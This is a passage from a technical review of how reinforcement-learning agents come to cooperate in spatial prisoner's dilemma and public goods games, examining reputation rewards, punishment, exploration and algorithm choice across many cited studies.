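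Some of these agents may have stuck with an early habit because their value estimates had not converged, which would be a simpler explanation than the distant expectations mentioned earlier. At γ = 1, an agent that repeats an action adds α times the latest reward to that action's value at every update, so the value grows without limit. Just below 1, values settle, but slowly. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999, the adjustment takes on the order of 10,000 updates, and the runs last 100,000 steps. Longer runs would show whether cooperation eventually rises.

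### Reputation that only guides exploration

Li and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with θ set to 0, so that reputation no longer affected the reward and the dilemma remained in full. Cooperation still rose when agents with low reputations explored more, and fell when agents with high reputations did. Raising δ as well still strengthened the effect. This is the best evidence in these models that a social signal can raise cooperation without changing the reward.

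However, part of the effect comes directly from the exploratory choices. Defectors have low reputations, and half of their exploratory choices are cooperative, so more exploration by defectors raises the cooperation level even if no agent changes its preference. More exploration by cooperators lowers it in the same way. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are neighbours and each compares itself with others 50 points away in reputation. At η = 1, the defector explores in 12% of its turns and the cooperator in 0.3%, so the defector cooperates in 6% of its turns instead of 1%. At η = −1, the cooperator explores in 12% of its turns and therefore defects in 6% of all its turns.

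To remove this effect, researchers could count the actions agents prefer instead of the actions they take. Any remaining gain would have to come from learning. It might come from reciprocity or from stale values, which last longer when cooperators rarely explore. These agents are self-regarding and cannot observe each other's reputations, so they cannot learn to treat reputable neighbours better.

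Cooperation also depended on the baseline exploration rate, ε₀. At θ = 0.6, b = 1.6 and η = 1, cooperation rose slightly as ε₀ increased from very low values, dropped sharply over an intermediate range, and then approached 50% as behaviour became random. Li and colleagues suggest that a little exploration corrects early mistakes, but more produces random defections that break up cooperative neighbourhoods. The dip was smaller at δ = 3 than at δ = 1, and larger at δ = 0.5. Because agents at θ = 0.6 were already rewarded for reputation, this result may not apply to agents learning from the game alone.

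### Counting the neighbours' payoffs

A model can make agents care about their neighbours' payoffs instead of adding a reputation bonus. *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2011) worked out how this changes the game. The agents in this model do not learn. Each occasionally reconsiders its action and usually picks the one with the higher utility, given its neighbours' current actions. An agent's utility is its own payoff with weight 1 − w, plus its co-players' payoffs from the same games with weight w.

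Such agents behave exactly like selfish agents playing a different game. The payoffs for matching actions stay the same, while the other two become

S′ = (1 − w)S + wT and T′ = (1 − w)T + wS.

For the weak game with b = 1.4, this gives:

| Weight on co-players' payoffs | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with a defector, S′ | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Defecting against a cooperator, T′ | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
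| Better action among defectors | tie | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Better action among cooperators | defect | defect | defect | cooperate |

With any positive weight w on neighbours' payoffs, an agent among defectors does better to cooperate, because this leaves its own payoff unchanged and gives each neighbour b. An agent among cooperators still does better to defect until w exceeds 1 − 1/b, or about 0.29 here. Between zero and this threshold, the agents are playing hawk-dove, where the best reply is the opposite of the opponent's move. Szabó and Szolnoki found that on a square lattice with little noise, this game produces a chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors. At higher weights everyone cooperates.

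In the strong game, by contrast, cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by b and raises its neighbour's by 1 + b. Both comparisons therefore change at the same weight, w = b/(1 + 2b), which is about 0.08 at b = 0.1. Agents defect everywhere below this weight and cooperate everywhere above it, and the payoffs never favour a chessboard.

The same difference explains the reputation chessboard. In the weak game, an agent gains nothing by defecting among defectors and 4(b − 1) by defecting among cooperators, so a modest bonus for cooperating outweighs the gain only among defectors. In the strong game, defecting gains 4b in both neighbourhoods, so the same bonus would outweigh the gain in both or in neither. Running the model of Li and colleagues with strong-game payoffs should therefore remove most of the chessboard.

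Two studies have reported chessboards among Q-learners that take account of their neighbours' payoffs. Fan and colleagues gave self-regarding learners a reward that increased with both their own payoff and a social payoff representing their neighbours' earnings. Cooperation rose markedly, and cooperators survived alongside defectors even at high temptation. In *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave agents a state based on their neighbours' actions and let them share payoff information. Cooperation again rose significantly, and a chessboard appeared when the strength of sharing was appropriate.

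Fan and colleagues clearly changed their agents' objective. Yang and colleagues describe their mechanism as sharing information, but their model produces a chessboard pattern at a particular sharing strength, as Szabó and Szolnoki's theory predicts when neighbours' payoffs enter the reward. If those payoffs do enter the reward, Yang and colleagues' agents also have a new objective, and the added information about neighbours' actions may not explain the rise in cooperation. Running the model with the same states but without payoff sharing would test whether the information alone raises cooperation.

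Fan and colleagues say that the social payoff leads agents towards socially optimal outcomes. In the weak game, however, a chessboard falls short of the optimum. At b = 1.4, every cooperator in a perfect chessboard earns nothing and every defector earns 5.6, for an average of 2.8, whereas everyone earns 4 under full cooperation. The chessboard is much better for the population than universal defection, but the cooperators, who make up half the agents, get no material benefit from it.

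### Reputation that makes neighbours matter

*Emergence of cooperation* combines reputation with concern for neighbours' payoffs. Its 10,000 Q-learners play the strong game, and each bases its choices on the number of cooperators among itself and its four neighbours. Cooperating raises an agent's reputation by a fixed step and defecting lowers it by the same amount, within a range of 0 to 1. An agent's reward is

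(1 − r) × own average payoff + r × neighbours' average payoff,

where r is the average reputation of its neighbours. Agents with disreputable neighbours care only about themselves, and agents with fully reputable neighbours care only about the neighbours' earnings.

The population could reach full cooperation at temptations up to b = 0.42, more than four times the usual setting of 0.1, with every size of reputation step tested. The outcome changed abruptly just above this value, and at around b = 0.45 to 0.47, runs with identical settings ended in either high cooperation or complete defection, depending on their random starting conditions. At b = 0.47, the cooperative runs reached about 80% cooperation. In one of them, clusters of cooperators took tens of millions of simulation steps to grow and spread across the lattice.

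The study's conclusion is that reputation achieves this without directly rewarding cooperation, by changing how agents use social information. Its own mathematics points to a more direct cause. Cooperating lowers an agent's average payoff by b and raises the neighbours' average by (1 + b)/4, because each neighbour averages over four games. The reward therefore favours cooperation when

r > 4b / (1 + 5b).

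The reward favours cooperation when the neighbours' average reputation exceeds 0.27 at b = 0.1, or 0.54 at b = 0.42. Reputations start at random with an average of 0.5, so in a typical neighbourhood the initial reward favours cooperation whenever b is below one third. At higher temptations, an agent needs neighbours with better reputations than this average, which it is most likely to find inside a cluster of cooperators. The population can end in either state because cooperators and defectors each create neighbourhoods that reward their own behaviour.

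A simplified theory in the same study supports this reading. Its agents respond to the immediate difference in reward instead of using Q-tables, and it tracks only the shares of neighbouring pairs in which both cooperate, both defect, or one does each. The theory reproduces the abrupt change at about b = 0.45, so the altered reward is enough to produce the main result without long-term planning or learned reciprocity.

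Learning probably also contributes to cooperation, though. In a cooperative run at b = 0.45, agents on average preferred cooperation when at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood, including themselves, had cooperated. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, the immediate reward favours cooperation only when three of the four neighbours cooperate. The agents cooperated more readily than that, perhaps because they had learned that cooperating improves their neighbours' later behaviour. A cooperator's reputation makes its neighbours give more weight to others, although it does not enter the cooperator's own reward.

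### Punishment by cooperators

Punishment instead makes defection less profitable. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, used the strong game at b = 0.1 on a 100 × 100 lattice. Each agent again counted the cooperators among itself and its neighbours. In each round, a cooperator punished all its defecting neighbours with probability 0.2. Each punished defector lost p, and the cooperator lost c for each defector it punished.

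Without punishment, 47% of the agents cooperated. When the cost of punishing was low, cooperation rose smoothly as the penalty increased. When the cost was high, weak penalties reduced cooperation. At a cost of 0.4, cooperation fell almost to zero at penalties up to 0.62, then jumped to a high level at 0.63. Near such jumps, the level of cooperation depended on the starting conditions and on the population's history, so the same cost gave different levels when it was being gradually raised than when it was being lowered again.

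The payoffs account for the harm from weak punishment. The table shows how much more an agent expects to earn in one round by cooperating than by defecting, with payoffs, penalties and costs added up over its neighbours:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Penalty 0.2, cost 0.4 | −0.72 | −0.60 | −0.48 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
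| Penalty 1, cost 0.525 | −0.82 | −0.52 | −0.21 | +0.10 | +0.40 |

Cooperators give up some of their own payoff to punish defecting neighbours, so punishment that greatly reduces the punisher's payoff makes cooperation less attractive where it is rare. If the penalty for defectors is weak, defecting is still better even when all the neighbours cooperate, so the dilemma remains and becomes harsher for isolated cooperators. With the strong penalty in the last row, cooperating is better when at least three neighbours cooperate. The dilemma then becomes a coordination game, in which both full cooperation and full defection can last.

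Zhao and colleagues observed this directly at a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.525. Cooperation first declined in every run. In some runs a few compact clusters of cooperators survived, grew and merged until they filled the lattice, while in others the clusters disappeared. As in *Emergence of cooperation*, agents in the successful populations learned to cooperate even when they had fewer cooperating neighbours than the immediate payoffs would justify.

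Cooperators in this model punish defectors automatically, so no agent can cooperate without punishing. An agent that did so would earn more than a punisher whenever it had a defecting neighbour, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. If learners had this option, many might take it, and the penalties that sustain cooperation could fade. The results therefore show the effects of punishment in a population that already punishes, but not how selfish learners would come to punish.

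### Whether social rewards are a fair assumption

A reasonable reply to the charge that these models remove the dilemma is that agents that care only about the payoffs of one game are unrealistic. People also care about their reputations and about others' earnings, and societies do punish. Li and colleagues argue that a good reputation brings lasting material benefits, such as access to cooperative partners and future resources, so a realistic reward should include it. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which gossip and the threat of exclusion made groups more cooperative. Szabó and Szolnoki point to charity, aversion to inequality and help between relatives.

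The reply is a good defence of the models as descriptions of societies that already have such rewards, but it is less good at explaining how cooperation arises among selfish learners. If reputation matters because it brings better partners, the model should contain partners who respond to it. In the models of Li and Du and their colleagues, the neighbours are fixed and cannot see an agent's reputation, so they treat a reputable agent no better than any other, and the bonus comes from the program itself. In *Emergence of cooperation*, a good reputation does change how the neighbours behave, but the model assumes that agents become more generous around reputable neighbours instead of letting them learn whether generosity benefits them.

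Agents that care about their neighbours' payoffs have to know what those payoffs are, so they lose one of the main advantages that Zheng and colleagues see in learning over copying.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, raise the related objection that methods that add social rewards to a learner's payoffs often don't explain where the extra reward comes from, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt it. They propose that agents agree in advance to give each other fixed shares of their actual earnings. They measure how severe the dilemma is by the largest share agents can keep while still making cooperation the best choice for everyone.

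In the strong game on a lattice, if each agent divides the transferred part equally among its four neighbours, this share is (1 + b)/(1 + 5b). Agents can therefore keep up to 73% of their payoffs at b = 0.1, and 46% at b = 0.42. The share they would have to give away, 4b/(1 + 5b), equals the reputation threshold in *Emergence of cooperation*. Transfers also remove the dilemma, but openly and with existing payoffs. Every agent does better under an agreement to make these transfers than under universal defection, so selfish agents have a reason to accept it, provided it can be enforced.

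Researchers could test whether reputation helps as information by adding it to the agent's state and keeping the game payoff as the reward. Agents could then learn to cooperate with reputable neighbours and defect against others, which would give everyone a material reason to build a reputation. Du and colleagues mention earlier studies that put reputation in the state and found that richer ways of judging it further increased cooperation on lattices. Those gains can be attributed to information alone only if the reward stayed the same. When Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours an agent could observe and kept the game payoff as the reward, cooperation peaked at only about 30%. Changing the neighbourhood size also changes the number of opponents, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of information, but cooperation was far below the level that changing the reward can produce.

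## Whether exploration helps or destroys cooperation

The explanations of cooperation imply different effects when agents choose at random more often. If stale values sustain cooperation, more exploration should end it, because agents then keep the values of both actions up to date. If reciprocity sustains cooperation, a few random choices should do little harm, but many would leave agents with nothing reliable to respond to. In a population stuck in defection, random choices may be the only way for agents to start cooperating. Studies from 2026 report both harm and benefit, partly because they use the word "exploration" for different procedures.

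### Constant, falling and softmax exploration

With a constant exploration rate, as in the lattice runs of Ku and colleagues, agents explore equally often while they learn and while researchers measure cooperation. If exploration decays instead, agents act mostly at random at first and gradually stop, so few random choices affect the final cooperation level. But the values they learned may still reflect a time when everyone was exploring.

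Decaying exploration can also stop learning before it is complete. In *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), the exploration rate is multiplied by a constant factor every round. If that factor is 0.999, an agent explores only about 1,000 times, however long the run lasts. Pairs of agents with a constant exploration rate never ended up colluding, the economists' term for cooperating with a competitor, but pairs with a decaying rate could, depending on the payoffs.

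A third procedure, softmax or Boltzmann exploration, makes the amount of randomness depend on the agent's values:

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp[−(value of cooperating − value of defecting) / τ]).

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. The formula has the same shape as the Fermi rule, but it compares an agent's own two values instead of two agents' payoffs. The table shows how often an agent takes its lower-valued action:

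| Gap between the two values | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 27% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.5 | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 48% | 38% | 27% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A temperature doesn't correspond to a fixed exploration rate. Even at τ = 0.1, an agent that slightly prefers defection cooperates often.

### One network for 900 agents

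The clearest evidence that exploration harms cooperation comes from *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026). In its experiments, 900 agents played the strong game on a 30 × 30 lattice. All the agents used the same deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values a Q-table would store. Its input was the last action of the agent and of each of its four neighbours. The network was trained on random batches from a shared memory of 90,000 entries, which held experience from every agent. The discount factor was 0.99.

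Weng and Lee trained the agents for 95,000 steps, steadily lowering the softmax temperature. They then turned learning off and measured cooperation over 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.10, so the agents still explored a little.

Weng and Lee summarise each schedule by B, the average temperature over the first half of training. Cooperation, averaged over 30 runs per setting, fell gradually as B or the temptation b increased. At b = 0.25 it stayed fairly high up to a B of about 0.2 and then declined steadily. For each B they also recorded the highest b, between 0.10 and 0.40, at which cooperation stayed above 55%, and this threshold fell as B rose. Cooperation also declined as B rose on lattices of up to 50 × 50 sites and with other network sizes, memory sizes, discount factors and training methods.

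Weng and Lee blame the shared network. They argue that agents in different circumstances send it conflicting training signals, until it can no longer represent cooperation and defection separately. As B increased, the average gap between the values of the two actions shrank towards zero, but the values themselves remained stable. Training had therefore converged on a solution with little cooperation.

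Limited network capacity is unlikely to be the cause. Five yes-or-no inputs give only 32 possible situations, and a hidden layer of 96 units is large enough to store separate values for all of them. Larger networks cooperated more at low exploration but did no better at high exploration. Outdated experience in the memory is also unlikely to be the cause, because the memory covers only the last 100 steps, and larger memories raised cooperation at low exploration.

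Weng and Lee measured the size of the shrinking gap but not its direction. Agents with no gap would cooperate half the time, whereas a cooperation level of 20% at τ = 0.10 requires values that favour defection by about 0.14. The agents had therefore learned a weak preference for defection rather than becoming indifferent. A weak preference is expected once neighbours stop responding to each other, because defecting then earns only b more.

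Weng and Lee reject a pure incentive explanation because cooperation collapsed even when the payoffs stayed the same. But exploration changes the incentives without changing the payoffs, because neighbours who often act at random respond less to what an agent does. In the earlier estimate for four neighbours, cooperation pays only if the neighbours' response r exceeds 4b/[(1 + b)γ]. Epsilon-greedy agents can reach a response of at most 1 − ε. At γ = 0.99 this gives:

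| Temptation b | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response needed | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.93 | more than 1 |
| Highest exploration rate that allows it | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.07 | none |

These limits are rough because they count only one round of responses and assume a different exploration rule. But even without any fault in the network, they reproduce the main pattern, in which agents tolerate less exploration as the temptation to defect grows.

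Weng and Lee repeated the test with greedy agents to check whether random choices during measurement caused the decline, and cooperation still fell. They describe this test as setting the temperature to 1, which under their formula would make choices more random. Small differences between action values would then keep cooperation near one half. The low levels they report therefore suggest the agents did act greedily.

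### Ten networks, extra signals and other layouts

As a possible remedy, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. As exploration increased, the temptation threshold fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered. They conclude that sharing each network among fewer agents protects cooperation.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the grouped agents cooperated so much less to begin with that Weng and Lee had to lower the threshold for collapse from 55% to 15%. At the measurement temperature of 0.10, agents that value defection exactly b more than cooperation still cooperate 27% of the time at b = 0.1, 12% at 0.2 and 5% at 0.3. Such agents would fall below 15% at about b = 0.17 without having learned to cooperate. Using ten networks therefore seems to remove most of the cooperation that exploration could have destroyed.

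The agents may have cooperated so much at low exploration because they shared a network. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that two players who share one Q-table can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift even without exploration, if the starting values are suitably optimistic. When the table changes, both players change together, so they don't have to discover cooperation separately in the same round. Agents that all used one network had the same advantage with all four neighbours, but with ten networks, about two thirds of the agents had no neighbour that shared their network.

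Players that share a table are also sensitive to exploration. None of Bertrand and colleagues' runs reached cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2, and they attribute this to win-stay, lose-shift becoming unstable. Their exploring players always take the lower-valued action, so this rate is equivalent to 0.4 under the usual rule of exploring at random. By Geng and colleagues' stability condition, win-stay, lose-shift stays stable up to a rate of about 0.51 for these payoffs and this discount factor. The players may therefore have failed to learn win-stay, lose-shift even though it was still stable.

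Weng and Lee also tried giving the single network more information. Adding the current temperature to its input helped a little at low and moderate exploration but hurt at high exploration. Adding a measure of training progress helped a lot, but only within a narrow range. With both signals, cooperation held steady and even rose slightly as B increased.

This fits the idea that the network needs to separate what it learns in noisy periods from what it learns in quiet ones. But the temperature falls in step with training progress, so within a run the two signals carry mostly the same information. Extra information does not easily explain why the two together worked so much better. The additional inputs may have changed how the network learned, or how it responded when the temperature was reset for measurement. Runs with uninformative extra inputs would test this.

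The study's abstract attributes the loss of cooperation to random networks, but in the detailed results cooperation was low at every level of exploration on small-world networks, where most links are local and a few are long-range. A random network with exactly four neighbours per agent gave almost the same results as the lattice, as did a network divided into modules. These agents therefore do not need compact clusters to cooperate.

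Weng and Lee suggest that long-range links disrupt local coordination, but a random network has even more such links. Another possible explanation is that the standard way of building small-world networks gives agents four neighbours only on average. Some agents have more and others fewer, which would not fit an input with exactly four places for neighbours' actions.

### Exploration that frees learners from defection

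Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* that exploration can help two learners cooperate in a stochastic game, where players' actions affect the environment as well as their payoffs. The learners use an actor-critic method, which stores action probabilities separately from estimated values and gradually shifts the probabilities towards the better action.

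An exploration strength η keeps those probabilities from becoming extreme. If z is the logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by that of defecting, it changes at the rate

value of cooperating − value of defecting − ηz.

The last term makes old preferences fade unless current values keep reinforcing them. In a game where the players' interests were directly opposed, this fading made patient players converge steadily instead of learning chaotically.

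In the cooperation example, the players start in a prosperous environment, where they play a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. If either defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, with a 5% chance of recovery each round. The discount factor is 0.9. The players never stop exploring, so the cooperation levels include exploratory moves. These levels come from equations for slow learning, not lattice simulations.

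According to these equations, cooperating in the prosperous environment becomes the better action once the other player cooperates more than about 48% of the time. Against a certain defector it is worse by 1. An agent with η = 0.5 would still cooperate with that defector 12% of the time, and one with η = 1.5 would do so 34% of the time. At the higher rate, each player's random cooperation makes cooperating more worthwhile for the other, until both pass 48%. Solving the equations gives these long-run levels:

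| Exploration strength η | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the prosperous environment | 13% or nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 52% or nearly 100% | 51% |

Where two levels of cooperation are possible, the starting probabilities determine which one results. Moderate exploration removes the outcome with widespread defection, but very strong exploration makes the players act almost at random.

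At rest, η works exactly like a softmax temperature, so these values can be compared with Weng and Lee's. The donation game is the strong game at b = 0.25 with payoffs four times as large, so an η of 1.5 corresponds to about 0.38 on their scale. That is well above the B of 0.2 where their agents' cooperation began to decline for the same temptation. A temperature of this size can therefore help cooperation in the stochastic game but harm it in Weng and Lee's. In the stochastic game, the environment punishes every defection, so the players don't have to learn to punish each other.

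Exploration can also help simpler learners. For the pairs of memoryless agents in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, cutting the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 lowered cooperation over much of the payoff range. The study counts rounds in which an agent *prefers* cooperation, so the fall is not just a drop in random cooperative moves. This result conflicts with the two-player theory of stale values. The reason may be that agents escape mutual defection less often when they explore less. At a rate of 0.00001, both players try cooperation together only once in 40 billion rounds, compared with once in 400 at 0.1.

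The same randomness makes cooperation harder to keep. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), pairs that escaped defection alternated between cooperation and disorganised periods, during which their values fell until they were trapped in defection again.

### Exploration among copiers

The lattice study that most directly supports exploration is *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), although its agents are not learners. In its model, 2,500 agents exchange free, non-binding signals before playing a donation game. Each of the eight possible strategies specifies whether to send a signal, and how to act when the other player sends one and when it doesn't. All but the two simplest strategies carry a reasoning cost. Agents copy neighbours by the Fermi rule, but with probability μ they adopt a random strategy instead. These random changes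 continue while cooperation is being measured.

Averaged over many temptations and reasoning costs, cooperation peaked when the exploration rate μ was about 0.001. Conditional cooperators, which cooperate only with agents that signal, spread through populations of defectors. Unconditional cooperators then replaced them, followed by agents that exploited the cooperators, and then defectors again. When μ was 0.00001, populations that started with defectors remained defectors. At 0.0001, waves of cooperation were large but rare. At 0.01 and above, random strategies broke up clusters of cooperators before they could grow.

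Exploration helped mainly on the lattice and similar networks. In a freely mixing population, it hardly raised cooperation. On scale-free networks, where cooperation was already almost complete, exploration only reduced it. A strong temptation or a high reasoning cost also removed the peak.

Song and colleagues equate μ with epsilon-greedy exploration, but the two work differently. A Q-learner that explores takes a random action for one round, and its Q-table changes only slightly. An agent that explores in this model adopts a random strategy and keeps it until it copies another agent or explores again. Meanwhile, its neighbours can copy that strategy. Exploration here works like mutation, because it can bring back strategies that have died out.

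*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* reports the closest comparison among lattice Q-learners, a slight rise in cooperation at low exploration rates. Its agents also kept exploring during measurement.

### Why exploration can have opposite effects

These findings are compatible because the effect of exploration depends on which outcomes are available and how agents start. Exploration can lead defecting agents to cooperate if they have a cooperative outcome to move to, such as the prosperous environment or win-stay, lose-shift. Otherwise, they return to defecting. If agents already cooperate, exploration can only disrupt their cooperation.

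How much disruption reciprocal agents suffer depends on how they recover from it. Under grim trigger with an exploration rate of 0.01, a pair cooperates for about 100 rounds before one player defects at random. It then takes about 40,000 rounds for both to cooperate by chance in the same round, against about two rounds to recover under win-stay, lose-shift. The first two rows of the table give the long-run cooperation levels of pairs that keep to these rules:

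| Exploration rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair using win-stay, lose-shift | 99% | 86% | 67% |
| Pair using grim trigger | 0.7% | 7% | 20% |
| Rounds in which neither of two agents deviates | 99% | 90% | 72% |
| Rounds in which none of five agents deviates | 98% | 77% | 44% |

The last row applies to a lattice agent and its four neighbours, who face more frequent disruption than a pair with the same exploration rate. The effect of exploration also depends on the agents' patience, measured by the discount factor γ. For pairs that remember one round, *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that the boundary between cooperative and uncooperative settings depends on the exploration rate multiplied by γ/(1 − γ) and a factor set by the learning rate. The same exploration rate can therefore fall on either side of the boundary, depending on γ and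 the learning rate.

A shared network adds the risk of contamination, in which experience from some agents' random behaviour changes the choices of all the others. While most agents act at random, an agent's cooperation has little effect on its neighbours, so the network correctly learns that defection earns a higher payoff. When exploration falls, all the agents therefore start with a preference for defection. With separate tables, a few agents might have kept a preference for cooperation and helped cooperation recover.

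But heavy early exploration does not always do lasting damage. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network shared by two players, first against a random opponent and then with an exploration rate that fell from 1 (completely random choice) to 0.01. The players moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. In Weng and Lee's study, B could be high because the temperature was high at the start of training, at the end, or both, so we cannot tell from B alone whether early or late exploration caused the collapse.

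### An experiment to separate the effects

In a lattice experiment, agents could see their own and their neighbours' last actions, as in Weng and Lee's study, but use 32-row tables instead of networks so that network capacity could not matter. The experiment would independently vary whether all agents share one table or each has its own, whether exploration is high or low in the first half of training, and whether it is high or low in the second half. Agents would start with a preference for defection in half the runs and for cooperation in the other half.

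After training, researchers would freeze the agents' value tables and measure cooperation with exploration off and then on. If exploration helps agents stop defecting, starting with high exploration and lowering it later should produce more cooperation than keeping it low throughout, but mainly in runs that start with defection. If random choices disrupt reciprocity, cooperation should fall when exploration is turned on, even though the values stay the same.

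To test for contamination, researchers can have only a 10 × 10 block of agents explore heavily and measure cooperation far from it. With separate tables, the disturbance can reach distant agents only by passing from neighbour to neighbour, but a shared table can carry it to them immediately. If cooperation far from the block falls at once under a shared table but not under separate ones, contamination is responsible. Repeating the shared-table run without training on the block's experience should then restore cooperation there.

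## Which findings survive a change of algorithm or set-up

The studies that disagree about exploration differ in how much their agents explore, but also in their algorithms, payoffs and networks, so exploration may not explain their different results. Other explanations of cooperation have the same problem. Most of the lattice results come from tabular Q-learning, often at a single exploration rate, so a mechanism found there might occur only in that model.

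### Replacing Q-learning

The smallest change of algorithm is to SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. A Q-learner values the next state by its best action, while a SARSA agent uses the action it actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + γ Q(s′, a′)].

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *The State-Action-Reward-State-Action Algorithm in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested SARSA on a 200 × 200 lattice. They argue that SARSA suits games better than Q-learning because Q-learning overestimates rewards. But at their exploration rate of 0.02, the next action is the lower-valued one in only 1% of updates. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two algorithms' update targets therefore differ on average by 0.9% of the gap in value between the two actions. Because the algorithms are so similar, their agreement is weak evidence that a result is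 general.

Their agents also copied one another. In one experiment, the agents used SARSA to choose a neighbour and the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy it. With payoffs of T = 1.02 and S = 0, a block of cooperators grew until it filled the lattice. In another experiment, some agents chose directly between cooperating and defecting, while the rest continued to copy. Cooperation was lowest when every agent copied, peaked when 70 to 80% chose for themselves, and fell when the share was higher. Yang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that learners surrounded by cooperators begin to exploit them.

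A mixed population again cooperated more than either kind of agent alone, as when Sheng and colleagues combined Q-learners with tit-for-tat players. But the best proportions were almost reversed. Cooperation on their lattice was highest when learners made up less than 20% of the population.

Replacing the Q-table with a neural network is a larger change. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used neural networks in the model mentioned earlier, in which more patient agents formed larger cooperative clusters. Their agents use convolutional networks to predict their neighbours' behaviour, estimate future payoffs from those predictions, and then choose whether to cooperate. The temptation to defect had little effect on cooperation in that model, but cooperation fell as temptation rose in the neural-network models of Weng and Lee and of Ren and Zeng.

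Networks also add settings that a Q-table does not have, so switching from a table to a network changes more than how agents store their values. For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues found that small training batches favoured cooperation when the agents' stored experience was limited, and large batches when it was plentiful.

### Policy learning in a different game

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network to output action probabilities directly and limits how far each update can move them. In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) applied a multi-agent version to the spatial public goods game, a group game related to the prisoner's dilemma. All 40,000 agents shared one policy, and a second network evaluated the state of the whole lattice during training.

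Each agent belongs to five overlapping groups of five. A contributor pays 1 into each group's pool, and the game multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among the members. A contributor gets back only r/5 of each unit it pays, so contributing loses money whenever r is below 5.

Agents that learned from these payoffs alone learned to choose the action with the higher immediate payoff, so they all defected below r = 5 and all contributed above it. At exactly 5, where both actions give the same payoff, cooperation averaged 42.5%. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* reports a much lower threshold of about r = 3.29 for table-based learners. Imitators using the Fermi rule needed an r of about 4.59 to begin cooperating.

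The comparison is loose because the two studies gave their agents different information and counted payoffs differently. But in both, the dilemma disappears at r = 5, so the Q-learners cooperated in a real dilemma and the PPO agents did not. One possible reason is that PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing stored action values, so it lacks the stale values that can bring Q-learners back to cooperation. The PPO agents could have learned to reciprocate, since they gave future rewards heavy weight (γ = 0.99) and could see how many neighbours cooperated, but they did not learn to within the 1,000 training iterations.

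Yang, Xiang and colleagues then added a local cooperation reward of 0.75 points for each cooperator among an agent and its four neighbours. The switch to full cooperation moved from r = 5.0 to r = 4.4. An agent's own contribution now earns it an extra 0.75, although they describe the original game as unaltered. Without the bonus, contributing to all five groups lowers an agent's payoff by 5 − r. The bonus therefore makes contributing the more rewarding action once r exceeds 4.25, close to the observed threshold. The reputation models also changed which action was more rewarding.

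Ordinary PPO, which lacks the network that evaluates the whole lattice, varied more from run to run. Rewarding randomness in the policy also produced some cooperation below r = 5, although part of that must be random choices.

*Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* illustrates a common difficulty in such comparisons.

That 2025 study uses a variant of Q-learning with two sets of values and also adds reputation, so a gain over ordinary Q-learning could come from either change.

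### Replacing the lattice

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) changed both the algorithm and the network. Each of the 32 agents had its own deep Q-network, with γ = 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.05. In each interaction, an agent met one neighbour chosen at random and saw only that neighbour's last action. A cooperator gave up a fifth of what the other player gained, which corresponds to the strong game at b = 0.25.

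They generated 100 networks of each of three types and measured how often both players defected in the last 100 of 100,000 rounds:

| Network | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random links | Chance that any two agents are linked, 0.1 to 1 | Mostly complete mutual defection above 0.2 |
| Small-world | Share of links rewired, with four neighbours on average | More mutual defection with more rewiring |
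| Scale-free | Links added with each new agent, 1 to 4 | More mutual defection with more links |

In the random networks, a linking probability of 0.2 gives each agent about six neighbours, so the result agrees with the decline that Ku and colleagues found beyond four neighbours. It also helps explain that decline. Son and colleagues' agents distinguish only two situations, however many neighbours they have, so a growing table cannot be what stops them from cooperating. This counts against information overload as a general explanation.

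Son and colleagues argue that having more neighbours works like a lower discount factor, because an agent is less likely to keep meeting opponents with the same strategy. For the small-world networks, where the average number of neighbours stays fixed, their explanation is that defection can spread faster along shorter paths.

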